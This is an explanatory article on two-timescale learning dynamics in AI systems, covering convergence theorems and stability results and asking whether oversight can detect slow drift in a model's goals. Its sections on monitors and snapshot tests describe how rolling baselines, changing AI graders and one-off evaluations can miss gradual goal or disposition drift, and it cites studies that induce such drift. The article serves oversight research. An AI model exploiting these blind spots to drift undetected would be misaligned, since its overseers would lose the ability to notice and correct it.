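# Fast and slow adaptation loops in AI systems, and whether oversight can track slow drift

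## What fast and slow adaptation loops are

Many self-adjusting systems adapt at more than one speed. A fast loop responds to events from moment to moment, while a slow loop changes over weeks or months and sets the conditions under which the fast loop works. In artificial intelligence, the fast loop may be the text a language model is working from during a conversation, and the slow loop may be the series of training runs through which a company revises the model.

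Mathematicians have long studied the conditions under which a fast loop and a slow loop that affect each other settle down together. People tend to watch the part of a system that moves quickly, so a second question, for oversight, is when the slow part can drift far without setting off an alarm tuned to the fast part.

### A thermostat with a moving set point

A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a set point, say 20 °C, and switches the heater on or off. Suppose someone, or a faulty dial, raises the set point by a tenth of a degree every week. The room's temperature, usually written x, belongs to the fast loop, which updates often or in large steps. The set point, written y, belongs to the slow loop, which updates rarely or in small steps.

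If the dial stopped moving, the room would warm or cool to a steady temperature and stay there. The frozen system is the fast loop with the slow variable, y, held fixed in this way. It comes to rest at the settled value, written λ(y) because it depends on y. With a good heater, λ(y) equals y, so setting the dial to 21 brings the room to 21. With a weak heater and a draughty window, the room might settle a degree lower.

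The timescale ratio, ε, is the speed of the slow loop divided by the speed of the fast one. Suppose the room warms at two degrees an hour for every degree it is below the set point. The dial moves at about 0.0006 degrees an hour, so for a gap of one degree ε is roughly 0.0003. A ratio that small means the loops are well separated, and the room trails the dial by only about 0.0003 °C.

Drift is the cumulative change in the slow variable, whether or not anyone intended it. After a year, the dial reads 25.2 °C. An alarm that sounds when the room is more than a degree away from the set point would have stayed silent all year, because the heating worked properly every day. An alarm with the same one-degree limit, measured from the original 20 °C, would have sounded after about ten weeks.

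### An actor-critic learner

The standard example from machine learning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error from rewards. An actor-critic program has two parts. The actor is the policy, the rule that picks actions. The critic estimates how much reward the current policy will go on to earn from each situation, and the program uses those estimates to improve the policy. Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, write such a pair in this general form:

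xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + α(n) · H(xₙ, yₙ, Wₙ₊₁)

yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + β(n) · G(xₙ, yₙ, Wₙ₊₁)

The critic's parameters are x and the policy's are y. W is random noise, which in reinforcement learning comes from the situations the program happens to encounter. H and G give the corrections, and α(n) and β(n) are the step sizes. Both parts update at every step, and the policy is slow only because its steps are smaller. The ratio β(n)/α(n), which corresponds to ε, shrinks toward zero as learning continues.

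Freeze the policy, and the critic's estimates converge to a settled value λ(y), its assessment of that one policy. This permits a simplification. Instead of following both parts, one can study the policy's motion as if the critic had always finished learning:

dy/dt = g(λ(y), y)

where g is the average of G over the noise. This is the reduced slow equation. A programmer could make it literally true by waiting for the critic to settle before each change of policy, but as Mahadevan and colleagues point out, the attraction of running both at once is that the policy never has to wait. Convergence theorems state when the shortcut is safe.

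The critic gets the larger steps because, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a critic that learns quickly reflects the value of the current policy and so gives better estimates of which way to change it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the theory to work by Borkar in 1997 and by Konda and Tsitsiklis in 2000. The programmer decides which of the two learns faster by choosing the step sizes. *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2022) analyses the reverse arrangement, in which the policy changes quickly and the value estimates change slowly.

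### Context and weights

In a large language model, the most familiar fast and slow pair is context and weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces. The context is the text the model works from on a given occasion, such as instructions, documents and the conversation so far. The terms come from older neural-network research on "fast weights". *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) explains the idea as updating a "fast" model on only the most relevant data, instead of the usual practice of updating a "slow" model on all of it.

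*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) extends the label "fast weights" to prompts, tool definitions and the code around a model, which are easy to change and affect behavior immediately. The model's parameters are the slow weights because they take more work to update and their effects persist across tasks. The paper's method, Fast-Slow Training, alternates between updating the two. In the main experiments, the prompts in use change only once for every six weight updates, but they still count as fast because one easy rewrite can change behavior substantially.

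In an ordinary chat, the user controls how quickly the context changes by sending messages, and the developer controls how quickly the weights change by deciding when to train the model.

### Nested Learning

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google, 2025) uses differences in update speed to describe learning systems in general. It treats a model and its training procedure as a set of nested learning problems. A component's update frequency is its number of updates per unit of time, where one unit is one update step over one data point. Component A is faster than component B if A has the higher frequency, or if their frequencies are equal and computing B's state requires computing A's first. The paper uses this ordering to sort components into levels, where a higher level means a lower frequency.

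A transformer, the usual design of a language model, has parts at both extremes of this scale. Its attention mechanism, which relates each piece of text to the rest of the context, has a frequency of infinity because it recomputes its result from the whole context each time. Its feed-forward blocks, which store much of what the model learned in training, have a frequency of zero once training ends. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes these in plain language as short-term and long-term memory, and proposes filling in the spectrum between them.

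The proposed "continuum memory system" does this with a chain of feed-forward blocks, each with its own chunk length C. A block accumulates corrections for C steps and then applies them together, so a block with a chunk length of 512 changes its weights once every 512 steps. In one variant, each faster block resets to an initial state that a slower level has learned when it reaches the end of its stretch of text. The designer fixes the update frequencies in advance by choosing the chunk lengths. Hope, the group's trial architecture, combines this memory with a component that learns to modify its own update rule.

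The definition is precise, but it counts updates and leaves out their size. It would not separate the actor from the critic by speed, since both update at every step, and it would rank the weights as faster than the prompts in Fast-Slow Training. A usable timescale ratio has to include both how often a component changes and how much it changes each time.

### Agents with memory

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by using tools, usually over many steps. *Continual learning for AI agents* (Chase, 2026) separates three layers in which an agent can learn: the model's weights; the harness, meaning the code that drives the agent together with its standing instructions and tools; and the context outside the harness, often called memory, which may differ from one user to the next. An agent can rewrite its memory during a task, or a separate job can extract lessons from the logs afterwards.

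If an agent rewrites its memory every hour and receives new weights from its maker every month, ε is about 1/720, counting updates alone. The weights are the slow variable, and the maker sets how fast they change. How fast the memory changes depends on the agent's decisions to write, user requests and the offline job's schedule.

But a memory that lasts for months is slow compared with the working text of a single task. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes adaptation within a single task from adaptation that carries over to later tasks. "Fast" and "slow" are relative terms, and an agent may contain several pairs of fast and slow loops.

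Freezing the weights therefore does not freeze the slow loop. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) studies agents whose prompts, memories, tools and routing rules change while the model stays fixed, and points out that updating any of these can disrupt behavior that used to be reliable. A self-evolving agent is one that alters its own memory, tools, workflow or weights based on experience. Drift can occur in any of the three parts of such a system's lasting state that Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*: the computing substrate it runs on, its stored artifacts such as memories and skills, and its model parameters.

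### Successive versions of a model

The slowest loop in common use runs from one released model to the next. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Continual Learning in Transition* that developers keep revising deployed models, and that each revision risks eroding what earlier ones established. Revising a model by training it further on new data is called continual fine-tuning. The slow variable is the model's weights, which change from one version to the next, and everything that happens during the life of one version belongs to the fast loop. The developer sets the slow loop's pace through decisions about training and release.

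That pace can be quick. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, retrains its coding model Composer on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* reports that the company can ship a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, it collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from real use, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests for regressions and deploys the result. The time these steps take determines how often the model can be updated. If an agent built on such a model rewrote its memory every hour, the memory would change only about five times for each change to the weights, so the two loops would hardly differ in speed.

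### What a change of goals can mean

Some slow variables are plain numbers, like a set point. The one that matters most to people overseeing an AI system is what the system tends to pursue, which can't be read off directly. Philosophy offers a workable substitute, which is to define goals through behavior. Under Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) takes as a starting point, a system has goals and beliefs if we can reliably predict its actions by assuming it has them, whatever goes on inside it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a related view, dispositionalism, on which desires are dispositions to behave. On this view, an agent wants to hold a party if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring the party about.

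A change of goals then becomes a shift in disposition, a stable tendency to behave in a given way, such as refusing harmful requests. Researchers can measure this shift by giving the system the same situations before and after a change and comparing how often it shows the relevant behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by training models on increasing amounts of harmful medical advice and checking whether their answers to questions that probe self-interest change. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) assigns an agent one goal, exposes it to a competing one, and defines drift as departure from the assigned goal. The two goals might be minimizing a portfolio's emissions and maximizing profit.

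Language models learn from human writing, so *Goal Encoding in LLMs* cautions against treating goal-like text as evidence of goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses at an animal's goals in most situations. No such list exists for language models, and observers are often unsure what a model believes, so one action may fit several combinations of belief and goal. Counting behavior avoids the dispute about inner goals, but the count covers only the situations in the test.

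### Why the slow variable is harder to measure

Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and each weekly update lowers that rate by 0.1 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 requests, chance alone moves the measured rate by about 0.7 points, so the test can't reliably detect the effect of one update. After a year the loss is 5.2 points, which the same test would show clearly if someone had kept the first result. The fast loop may produce thousands of observations a day, while the weekly updates produce 52 a year.

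Also, observers often learn about the slow variable only through the fast one. In July, the heater stays off whether the thermostat is set to 20 or 23 degrees, so the room's temperature doesn't show the setting. Control engineers use the term persistent excitation for inputs varied enough that every parameter can be identified from the output. Similarly, testing a model without harmful requests doesn't show how it would respond to them.

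### Monitors and snapshot tests

A monitor is a rule that raises an alarm when a measured quantity departs from a baseline. A fixed baseline is set once, at the start. A rolling baseline is computed from recent data, so a gradual change can become part of the baseline without raising an alarm. Two numbers describe how well a monitor works: the false-alarm interval, which is the average number of observations between alarms when nothing has changed, and the detection delay, which is the time from the start of a change to the alarm. Making a given monitor less sensitive lengthens both.

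A snapshot test, such as a set of questions that a developer runs before releasing a model, evaluates one version of a system at one time, regardless of the updates that led to it. Gong and colleagues call this evaluating a state, and they distinguish it from evaluating an accepted update (the difference between two consecutive states), a trajectory of many updates, or a lineage that includes any successor systems. A system can pass every snapshot test while scoring slightly lower each time. Comparing the scores would reveal the decline, but only if the test stayed the same. Developers increasingly use AI models as graders, and if the grader changes between versions, the scores are no longer comparable and can hide the decline. Gong and colleagues therefore compare consecutive versions using a common reference evaluator.

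## Convergence theorems for two coupled learning loops

Stochastic approximation is the theory of programs that improve a guess through many small, noisy corrections. Robbins and Monro introduced it in 1951 to find the root of a function that they could observe only with errors. The two-timescale version covers two such programs that run at once and affect each other's corrections. Its main theorem gives conditions under which both converge. Most of the work in applying the theorem to an AI system is checking those conditions.

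### The updates and their step sizes

The general form of the updates given earlier becomes easier to analyse after splitting each correction into its average and the noise around that average, as Borkar (2024) does in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + α(n) · [h(xₙ, yₙ) + Mₙ₊₁]

yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + β(n) · [g(xₙ, yₙ) + M′ₙ₊₁]

Here h and g are the average corrections to the fast and slow variables. M and M′ are noise terms whose expected value is zero, given everything that has happened so far. The step sizes have to meet three conditions:

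Σ α(n) = ∞ and Σ β(n) = ∞

Σ [α(n)² + β(n)²] < ∞

β(n)/α(n) → 0

The step sizes sum to infinity, so the program can move as far as it needs to from a bad starting point. The sum of their squares is finite, which gives the accumulated noise finite variance, so the noise eventually stops moving the guess. The last condition makes the timescale ratio ε shrink to zero.

The choice α(n) = n^−0.6 and β(n) = n^−0.9 satisfies all three. A sum of powers n^−p is infinite when p is at most 1 and finite when p is larger. The steps have exponents 0.6 and 0.9, so their sums are infinite, and their squares have exponents 1.2 and 1.8, so the sums of squares are finite. The ratio β(n)/α(n) is n^−0.3, so the two loops start out equally fast and the second gradually slows relative to the first. The ratio is 1 at the first step, 0.13 after a thousand steps and 0.016 after a million.

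### From noisy updates to two equations

The proof replaces the noisy updates with two differential equations, one for each clock.

Take a clock that advances by α(n) at step n. Over a stretch of this fast time, x makes many small moves, the noise mostly cancels, and the sum of the corrections approaches an integral. Over the same stretch, y moves by an amount proportional to β/α, which tends to zero. So in the limit x follows the frozen fast equation, with y as a constant:

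dx/dt = h(x, y)

If this equation has a single stable resting point, that point is the settled value λ(y).

Now take a clock that advances by β(n) instead. One unit of slow time contains about α/β units of fast time, a number that grows without limit, so x has ample time to reach λ(y) before y moves noticeably. Substituting λ(y) for x gives the reduced slow equation:

dy/dt = g(λ(y), y)

With the example step sizes, around the millionth step, one unit of fast time takes about 4,000 updates and one unit of slow time takes about 250,000, so the fast loop goes through about 63 units of its own time for each unit of the slow loop's. After a million updates, the slow clock has reached only about 30 units, compared with about 630 for the fast clock.

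Separating the speeds can stabilize a system as well as simplify its analysis. Vidyasagar (2026), in *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, points out that some coupled systems, including actor-critic learners, are unstable when both parts move at the same speed but stable when one is slow enough. For example, suppose the fast variable x follows h = 3y − x and the slow variable y follows g = 2y − x. On its own, y would grow because of the term 2y. But x settles at λ(y) = 3y, so the reduced slow equation is dy/dt = 2y − 3y = −y, which brings y to zero. At equal speeds, x reacts too late and the pair spirals outward. With y ten times slower, both variables settle at zero.

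### The theorem and its assumptions

Let y* be the resting point of the reduced slow equation. Under the assumptions below, the following holds with probability one:

xₙ − λ(yₙ) → 0

(xₙ, yₙ) → (λ(y*), y*)

The fast loop catches up with its moving target, and then the pair converges to a single point.

The theorems assume that the average corrections are Lipschitz, meaning that a change in x or y changes them by at most a fixed multiple of its size. This excludes abrupt switches. The noise must have zero mean, and its variance may grow no faster than the squared size of x and y.

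A more demanding assumption is that the frozen fast loop has exactly one settled value for each y and reaches it from any starting point. If it had two, x would approach one or the other depending on the history of the run, g(λ(y), y) would have two values, and there would be no single reduced slow equation. A critic that is linear in its parameters can satisfy the assumption if its data provide persistent excitation, but a neural network whose loss has many local minima generally can't. The slow equation must also have exactly one resting point, y*, and reach it from any starting point.

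The last assumption is that x and y stay bounded with probability one. The argument about noise depends on this, because the noise may grow with x and y, and its total variance is finite only if they stay bounded. This assumption is awkward because it concerns how the run turns out, which a designer wants to know in advance.

A quantity can have a bounded mean square across runs and still be unbounded within a single run. Suppose that at each step n, independently, a quantity equals √n with probability 1/n and otherwise equals zero. Its mean square is exactly 1 at every step. But the probabilities 1/n add up to infinity, so the quantity almost surely jumps to √n infinitely often, with jumps that grow without bound. Mahadevan and colleagues use this kind of example to argue that a 2025 convergence proof by Chandak, Haque and Bambos fails because it relies on inferring bounded runs from bounded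 averages.

### Proving that the loops stay bounded

Borkar's original 1997 theorem assumed boundedness and noise that was independent from one step to the next. Later work has mostly tried to remove these two assumptions.

Lakshminarayanan and Bhatnagar removed the first in 2017. *Multi Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (2021), which extends their result to any number of loops, describes their conditions as the first to guarantee boundedness for general two-timescale updates. Their method examines how the corrections behave when x and y are very large. It replaces h(x, y) with h(cx, cy)/c, does the same for g, and lets c grow, which leaves only the part of each correction that grows in proportion to x and y. If the remaining equations pull x and y back toward zero, iterates that move far from zero must return. The test cannot detect a pull toward zero when corrections grow more slowly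 than the variables, because the rescaled corrections vanish. Vidyasagar notes this limitation for the single-loop version.

Independent noise describes reinforcement learning poorly, because the situation a program meets next depends on its current one. Noise with this kind of dependence is called Markovian. According to Mahadevan and colleagues, two earlier attempts to handle it kept other restrictions. Karmakar and Bhatnagar (2021) did not let the fast variable influence the slow one, and Panda and Bhatnagar (2025) projected the iterates back into a fixed region whenever they left it. Projection guarantees that the iterates stay bounded, but it changes the algorithm.

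Mahadevan and colleagues do without both restrictions. Previous proofs had tried to bound the fast variable by the current size of the slow one. That bound isn't available here, so they use the largest size the slow variable has reached so far:

‖xₙ‖ ≤ K · (1 + max ‖yₘ‖ over m ≤ n)

where K is finite but may differ from run to run. To prove it, they divide fast time into stretches of roughly equal length. If x is much larger than y at the start of a stretch, the frozen fast equation pulls x toward its settled value, whose size is at most proportional to that of y. The pair can't grow over that stretch. Any lasting growth must therefore come through y. They then repeat the analysis on the slow clock, where the limiting slow equation pulls y back toward zero, so y can't grow forever either. Convergence follows from boundedness by the argument about the two clocks.

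Their main application is a method for estimating the value of one policy from data that another policy generated. They leave actor-critic methods to future work. These are harder because the slow variable is the policy itself, and changing it changes the data both loops learn from.

Vidyasagar proves boundedness differently. He assumes that each loop has a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls as the loop approaches rest. If the expected energy falls by more than the noise adds, the same calculation proves both boundedness and convergence. Within limits, the method also works with corrections that are wrong on average and noise whose variance grows over time. Vidyasagar acknowledges that it works poorly when the equations have several solutions.

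### How quickly the loops settle

A theorem about the limit is of little use to someone who has to stop after a million steps. Singh, Borkar and Moulines (2026), in *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, give rates that hold on almost every run. For step sizes that shrink like n^−a and n^−b, with a between 1/2 and b, and b at most 1, the distance between x and its settled value shrinks at least as fast as

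n^−r · √(log n), where r = min(a/2, b − a)

The a/2 comes from noise, which perturbs x by about the square root of x's step size. The b − a comes from lag, since x trails a target that moves at relative speed β/α. Raising a reduces the noise but increases the lag. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.9, both terms equal 0.3, so cutting the error tenfold takes about 2,000 times as many steps, even ignoring the logarithm. The best exponent this bound can give is 1/3, at a = 2/3 and b = 1.

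These rates require stricter conditions. For every fixed y, the average fast update must bring any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor. After each step, the program projects the slow variable back into a bounded region with flat sides. The theorem also assumes that the fast variable x stays within a fixed bound, although an extension enforces this by projecting x as well. The rates therefore depend partly on the assumption that Mahadevan and colleagues had removed.

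How fast the slow loop converges depends on its equation. If its distance from its resting point, measured by a suitable Lyapunov function, falls by a fixed proportion per unit of slow time, both loops can converge with exponents arbitrarily close to 1/3. If the pull weakens near the resting point and the slow steps shrink like 1/n, the guaranteed rate can drop to a power of log n. This is because slow time is the sum of the slow step sizes, and with steps of 1/n that sum is only about 14 after a million updates and 21 after a billion.

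Fluctuations in the fast loop can hold the slow loop back in a less obvious way. Suppose x wobbles symmetrically around its settled value, and the slow correction depends on the absolute size of the wobble. The wobble averages to zero, but its absolute size doesn't, so it pushes y steadily in one direction. Sarkar and Aggarwal (2026), in *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, calculated the cost in a simplified model with slow steps proportional to 1/k and fast steps proportional to k^−a. The mean-squared slow error is at most a constant times

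k^−1 + k^−a(1+ρ)

where ρ runs from 0, for a dependence with a sharp corner like the absolute value, to 1, for a smooth curve. With a = 0.6 and a sharp corner, the error shrinks like k^−0.6 instead of k^−1. At a million steps, those two powers differ by a factor of about 250. A matching lower bound shows that no better rate is possible in general without changing the update. For smooth curves, the second term shrinks faster than the first and does no harm.

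Sarkar and Aggarwal also restored the k^−1 rate in their model by adding a third loop that runs at an intermediate speed. This loop estimates the push and subtracts it from the slow correction. But in a general system, the push is mixed with everything else that moves the slow variable, and separating them requires the settled value, which is usually unknown.

### Several resting points, or none

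Training a neural network usually means minimizing a non-convex loss, which may have many local minima where training could converge. Other systems cycle and never converge. In a 2024 paper, Borkar examines how much of the theorem still holds in such cases.

With y held fixed, the fast loop may no longer settle to a single value, but it has at least one invariant distribution, which describes the share of time x spends in each region. The slow loop then moves according to its correction averaged over that distribution. If there are several invariant distributions, the reduced slow equation becomes a differential inclusion, which gives a set of permitted velocities for each y instead of just one. Borkar proves that y ends up following permitted motions within an "internally chain transitive" set. Roughly, this is a set in which one can get from any point to any other by following permitted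 motions, with arbitrarily small jumps between them. Such a set can be a single resting point or a cycle.

The conclusion is much weaker than the original. Suppose the frozen fast equation is dx/dt = x − x³ and the slow correction is g = x − y. The fast equation has stable resting points at −1 and 1 and an unstable one at 0. A noisy run will normally bring x to −1 or 1, and y will follow it there. But mixtures of invariant distributions are also invariant, and a suitable mixture can give x any average between −1 and 1, so the general theorem allows y to come to rest anywhere in that interval.

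Narrowing this down would require a principle for choosing among the invariant distributions, which Borkar leaves as an open problem. He explains that an established theory of small random disturbances, which suggests that noise should favor the most stable distributions, doesn't carry over because the noise in these algorithms fades too quickly along with the step sizes. He also still assumes boundedness.

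For a deep network, the theorems guarantee only that the slow variable ends up somewhere self-consistent, which allows two runs of the same program to end in different places.

### When the slow loop edits structure

All these results treat the slow variable as a list of numbers that changes in small steps. Many slow loops in AI instead add a rule, replace a tool or rewrite a workflow. In *Teleodynamic Learning*, ter Horst and Zambrano (2026) try to bring such changes into the same framework.

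Their program classifies data with logical rules. Its inner loop adjusts the numerical parameters of the existing rules after each example. Its outer loop can create a rule, split one that has made a mistake, or do nothing. It picks the action with the lowest total of prediction error and penalties for complexity and energy. Correct predictions add energy, while wrong predictions and creating or splitting rules reduce it. On Iris, a classic dataset of measurements from 150 flowers, the program classified 93.3% of test examples correctly, compared with 91.1% for logistic regression.

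Ter Horst and Zambrano connect their work to two-timescale theory through a proposition that the fraction of steps with a structural edit tends to zero, which would make the outer loop slow in the long run. But they don't prove it. They "expect" the probability of an edit to vanish, given the energy costs, waiting periods and complexity penalties, and their appendix of proofs omits the proposition. They do prove that structure eventually freezes, but only because the program stops all edits after 500 steps or 20 changes. They list convergence of the outer loop without such caps as an open question.

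The experiments don't settle the matter either. Most runs reportedly stopped editing before the caps took effect. But without the scheduled freeze, the program built more than 40 rules instead of 22, and its accuracy on Iris fell to 86.7%, which suggests that the loop doesn't reliably stop itself.

The paper's convergence theorem for the inner loop assumes fixed rules, so it doesn't cover a system whose rules change. The proof also relies on a convex loss, although the paper presents the guarantee as independent of convexity.

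Even a proof of the missing proposition would not be enough. Suppose a program made an edit at steps 1, 4, 9, and every later square number. After a million steps, it would have made 1,000 edits, at 0.1% of all steps, and that fraction would keep falling toward zero. But the edits would never stop, and nothing would limit their cumulative effect. In the standard theorem, the slow steps also shrink in size. Making structural edits rarer doesn't make them smaller, and a single edit may abruptly change the settled value or add new parameters to the fast loop.

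### Constant step sizes

In practice, people often keep step sizes constant. The influence of the starting point then decays exponentially, and the system can keep responding when conditions change, which matters for a model in continuing use. However, the system no longer converges to a point.

The clearest case is when both corrections are linear. Kwon, Dotson and colleagues (2024) prove in *Two-Timescale Linear Stochastic Approximation* that the two variables then converge instead to a stationary distribution, a cloud of values whose shape stops changing. The center of the cloud generally differs from the resting point by an amount proportional to the step sizes.

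Curvature makes things worse. Lamouri, Baudry and Gast (2026) show in *The Bias of Nonlinear Two-Time-scale Stochastic Approximation under Constant Step-Sizes* that, for nonlinear corrections, both the mean-squared error and the bias eventually fall to the order of

α + β²/α²

and stay there. They assume that both variables remain in bounded regions and that each loop has a strong pull toward a single resting point. Suppose the fast step α is 0.01. With a slow step of 0.001, the two terms are equal, at 0.01 each. Reducing the slow step to 0.0001 almost eliminates the second term but leaves the first untouched. Below β = α^1.5, which is 0.001 here, the α term can't be improved in general. Past that point, slowing the slow loop further doesn't improve the guarantee, because the fast loop's own jitter keeps pushing it off center.

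Averaging over a long run reduces the fluctuations but does not remove the bias, as Madhusudanarao and Singh (2026) show in *Stationary Bias and Extrapolation in Nonlinear Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation*. Their formula for the bias, which assumes that the run stays close to the resting point, contains terms proportional to α, β and β²/α. A second run with both step sizes halved can help. Its leading bias is half as large, so doubling its average and subtracting the first run's average cancels the leading bias. If the ratio between the step sizes also changes, the correction needs different weights.

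*Convergence Rate in Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation with State (Time)-Dependence* (2025) credits Shen and Chen with showing in 2022 that the two loops can converge exactly with a constant ratio β/α, under stricter conditions on the corrections. The loops then converge like a single one.

### The resting point and the designer's intention

Even if a system met every assumption, the theorem would guarantee convergence only to y*, the point where the slow corrections average to zero once the fast loop has settled. The source of those corrections determines y*, which may not be where the designers wanted the system to go.

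Suppose the faulty thermostat dial from earlier creeps toward 30 °C, although its owner wants 20 °C. Let h = y − x for the room and g = 30 − y for the dial. Both functions are smooth, the settled value is λ(y) = y, and the only resting point is y* = 30. With suitable step sizes and well-behaved noise, the theorem applies and guarantees that the room converges to 30 °C. The gap between the room and the dial shrinks to zero so, as before, an alarm set on that gap would give no warning.

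The same limit applies to learning programs. Singh and colleagues prove that an actor-critic program approaches the best value achievable "within the constrained policy class", meaning the policies that the projection step allows. Value here means expected reward, so if the reward omits something the designers care about, the optimum doesn't account for it either.

Cursor's coding model is updated using rewards derived from users' reactions, and it has no convergence proof of this kind. If its weights did converge, they would do so at a point where those reactions produced no correction on average. The model might then write excellent code, or it might write code whose faults users rarely notice. To find out which, someone would have to test the code against a standard other than users' reactions.

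## How the guarantees fail when the slow loop moves

The convergence theorems let the timescale ratio ε shrink to zero, so the slow loop almost stands still in the end. In a system that people keep revising, ε stays above zero and the slow variable keeps moving. Singular perturbation theory covers this case. It deals with pairs of equations of the form

dy/dt = g(x, y)

ε dx/dt = h(x, y)

where a small ε makes x fast. Setting ε to zero puts x at its settled value λ(y) and leaves the reduced slow equation.

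Tikhonov's 1952 theorem justifies this shortcut over a finite period. Suppose the frozen fast loop is stable at λ(y) for every y along the way, and x starts close enough to move toward λ(y). As ε shrinks, the path of y approaches the solution of the reduced equation, and x stays near λ(y) after a short initial adjustment. *Slow passage through a transcritical bifurcation in piecewise linear differential systems* (Pérez-Cervera and Teruel, 2024) summarizes a later theory by Fenichel, which adds that the gap between x and λ(y) is proportional to ε. That theory stops applying where the resting point loses its stability. Neither result specifies how small ε must be.

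### How small ε has to be

Take the earlier example of a slow variable that would run away on its own, with the sign of x reversed:

dy/dt = 2y + x

ε dx/dt = −x − 3y

Here x settles at −3y, and the reduced slow equation is again dy/dt = −y, so both simplified systems are stable. But the full pair of linear equations is stable only if its coefficient matrix has a positive determinant and a negative trace (the sum of the terms by which each variable feeds back on itself). The determinant is 1/ε, which is always positive, but the trace is 2 − 1/ε, so the full system is stable only when ε is below 0.5.

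At ε = 0.01, the pair decays at a rate of 1.03, close to the predicted 1. At 0.5, it oscillates forever. At 0.6, the oscillations double in size about every four units of time.

This limit does not appear in the reduced equation. If the 2 is replaced with 20 and the 3 with 21, the reduced equation is still dy/dt = −y, but the pair is stable only for ε below 0.05. An agent whose memory changes five times for each change to its weights has a ratio of about 0.2, counting updates alone. The first system would be stable at that ratio, but the second would not.

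*On Fixed-Time Stability for a Class of Singularly Perturbed Systems* (2024) points out that a full system may fail to come to rest within a fixed time even if both of its simplified systems do. One also has to check how strongly the loops disturb each other. *Quadratic-type Lyapunov functions for singularly perturbed systems* (Saberi and Khalil, 1984) does this with a suitably weighted sum of two energies, one for each loop. If the sum always falls, the pair is stable.

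In the example, let z = x + 3y be the distance of the fast variable from its settled value, and take the total energy E = (3y² + z²)/8. Then

dE/dt = −(3/4) y² − (1/4)(1/ε − 3) z²

which is negative whenever ε is below 1/3. No other weighting of y² and z² raises that limit, although the pair is in fact stable up to 1/2. The method errs on the safe side, and by how much depends on the energies one starts with. *Contraction based stabilization of nonlinear singularly perturbed systems* (2015) makes the same observation about a nonlinear example, where the best weighting of two chosen energies guarantees stability up to ε = 0.4246.

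Other methods also give usable limits. For an optimization program that steers a physical system, *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) reports a speed limit proportional to how strongly the physical system returns to its settled state. *Online Feedback Optimization and Singular Perturbation via Contraction Theory* (2023) derives an explicit limit on ε, provided that any two paths converge in both the reduced system and the fast loop. All these limits depend on constants that engineers can measure for a motor or a power grid but that are much harder to estimate for a language-model agent.

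Too little separation between the two loops' speeds is at least easy to notice, because the fast variable swings more and more widely. A monitor on the fast loop will detect this, and slowing the slow loop fixes the problem.

### Stable snapshots along an unstable path

Markus and Yamabe published a more surprising failure in 1960. The fast variable x now has two components and follows dx/dt = A(t)x, where the slow loop sets the matrix A(t):

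first row: −1 + 1.5 cos² t, 1 − 1.5 sin t cos t

second row: −1 − 1.5 sin t cos t, −1 + 1.5 sin² t

The eigenvalues of a matrix give the rates at which deviations grow or decay, and a negative real part means decay. Freeze A(t) at any moment and its eigenvalues are (−1 ± i√7)/4. The real part is always −0.25, so every frozen system spirals in to zero. Yet the moving system has the solution

x(t) = e^(t/2) · (−cos t, sin t)

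which grows about 148-fold in ten units of time.

Josić and Rosenbaum explain how the deviation can keep growing in *Unstable Solutions of Non-Autonomous Linear Differential Equations*. A(t) is a fixed matrix that rotates at one radian per unit of time. Without the rotation, every deviation would eventually shrink to zero, but deviations in certain directions would grow first. If the matrix rotates at the right speed, the deviation always points in one of those directions, so it never starts to shrink. In a frame that rotates with the matrix, the coefficients are constant and the two growth rates are 0.5 and −1.

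Their theorem shows that solutions grow when this matrix turns in its original direction at between 0.29 and 1.71 radians per unit of time. Outside that range, the system is stable. The frozen eigenvalues are the same at every speed, so no test of a frozen system could distinguish the safe speeds from the dangerous ones.

A moving system can also be stable when every frozen version of it is unstable. Josić and Rosenbaum discuss an example by Wu in which the moving system is stable even though every frozen system has an eigenvalue of 2, which makes it unstable.

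Both errors disappear if the matrix changes slowly enough. *Control in finite and infinite dimension* (2023) traces the problem to the eigenvectors, the directions that go with the eigenvalues. Rewriting the system in terms of those directions adds a term proportional to how fast they move, and that term can outweigh the decay. If the matrix changes slowly, the term is small. Desoer (1969), in *Slowly varying system ẋ = A(t)x*, credits Rosenbrock with proving that stability of the frozen systems then carries over, and gives explicit bounds on how fast the matrix can change. *Instability of slowly varying systems* (1972) proves the converse for systems with some growing directions. If no eigenvalue comes near the boundary between growth and decay, a system that changes slowly enough has solutions that grow without bound.

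### Changes that come in jumps

New model versions and new tools arrive in jumps, so they can't be described by the speed of a smooth change. The thing to measure is the dwell time, which is control theorists' term for how long a system stays in one configuration before the next change.

A hypothetical system carries two error terms, u and v, from one step to the next. Each step under version A turns (u, v) into (0.5u + 2v, 0.5v). Version B swaps the roles, giving (0.5u, 2u + 0.5v). Either version, run alone, eventually brings both errors to zero. Under A, for example, an initial error of (0, 1) becomes (2, 0.5), then (2, 0.25), then (1.5, 0.125), and keeps shrinking. But if the two versions alternate at every step, the errors grow about 4.5-fold with each pair of steps. If each version runs for four steps before the switch, the errors still grow slightly. If each runs for five, the errors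 shrink to about 0.39 times their size with each round of ten steps.

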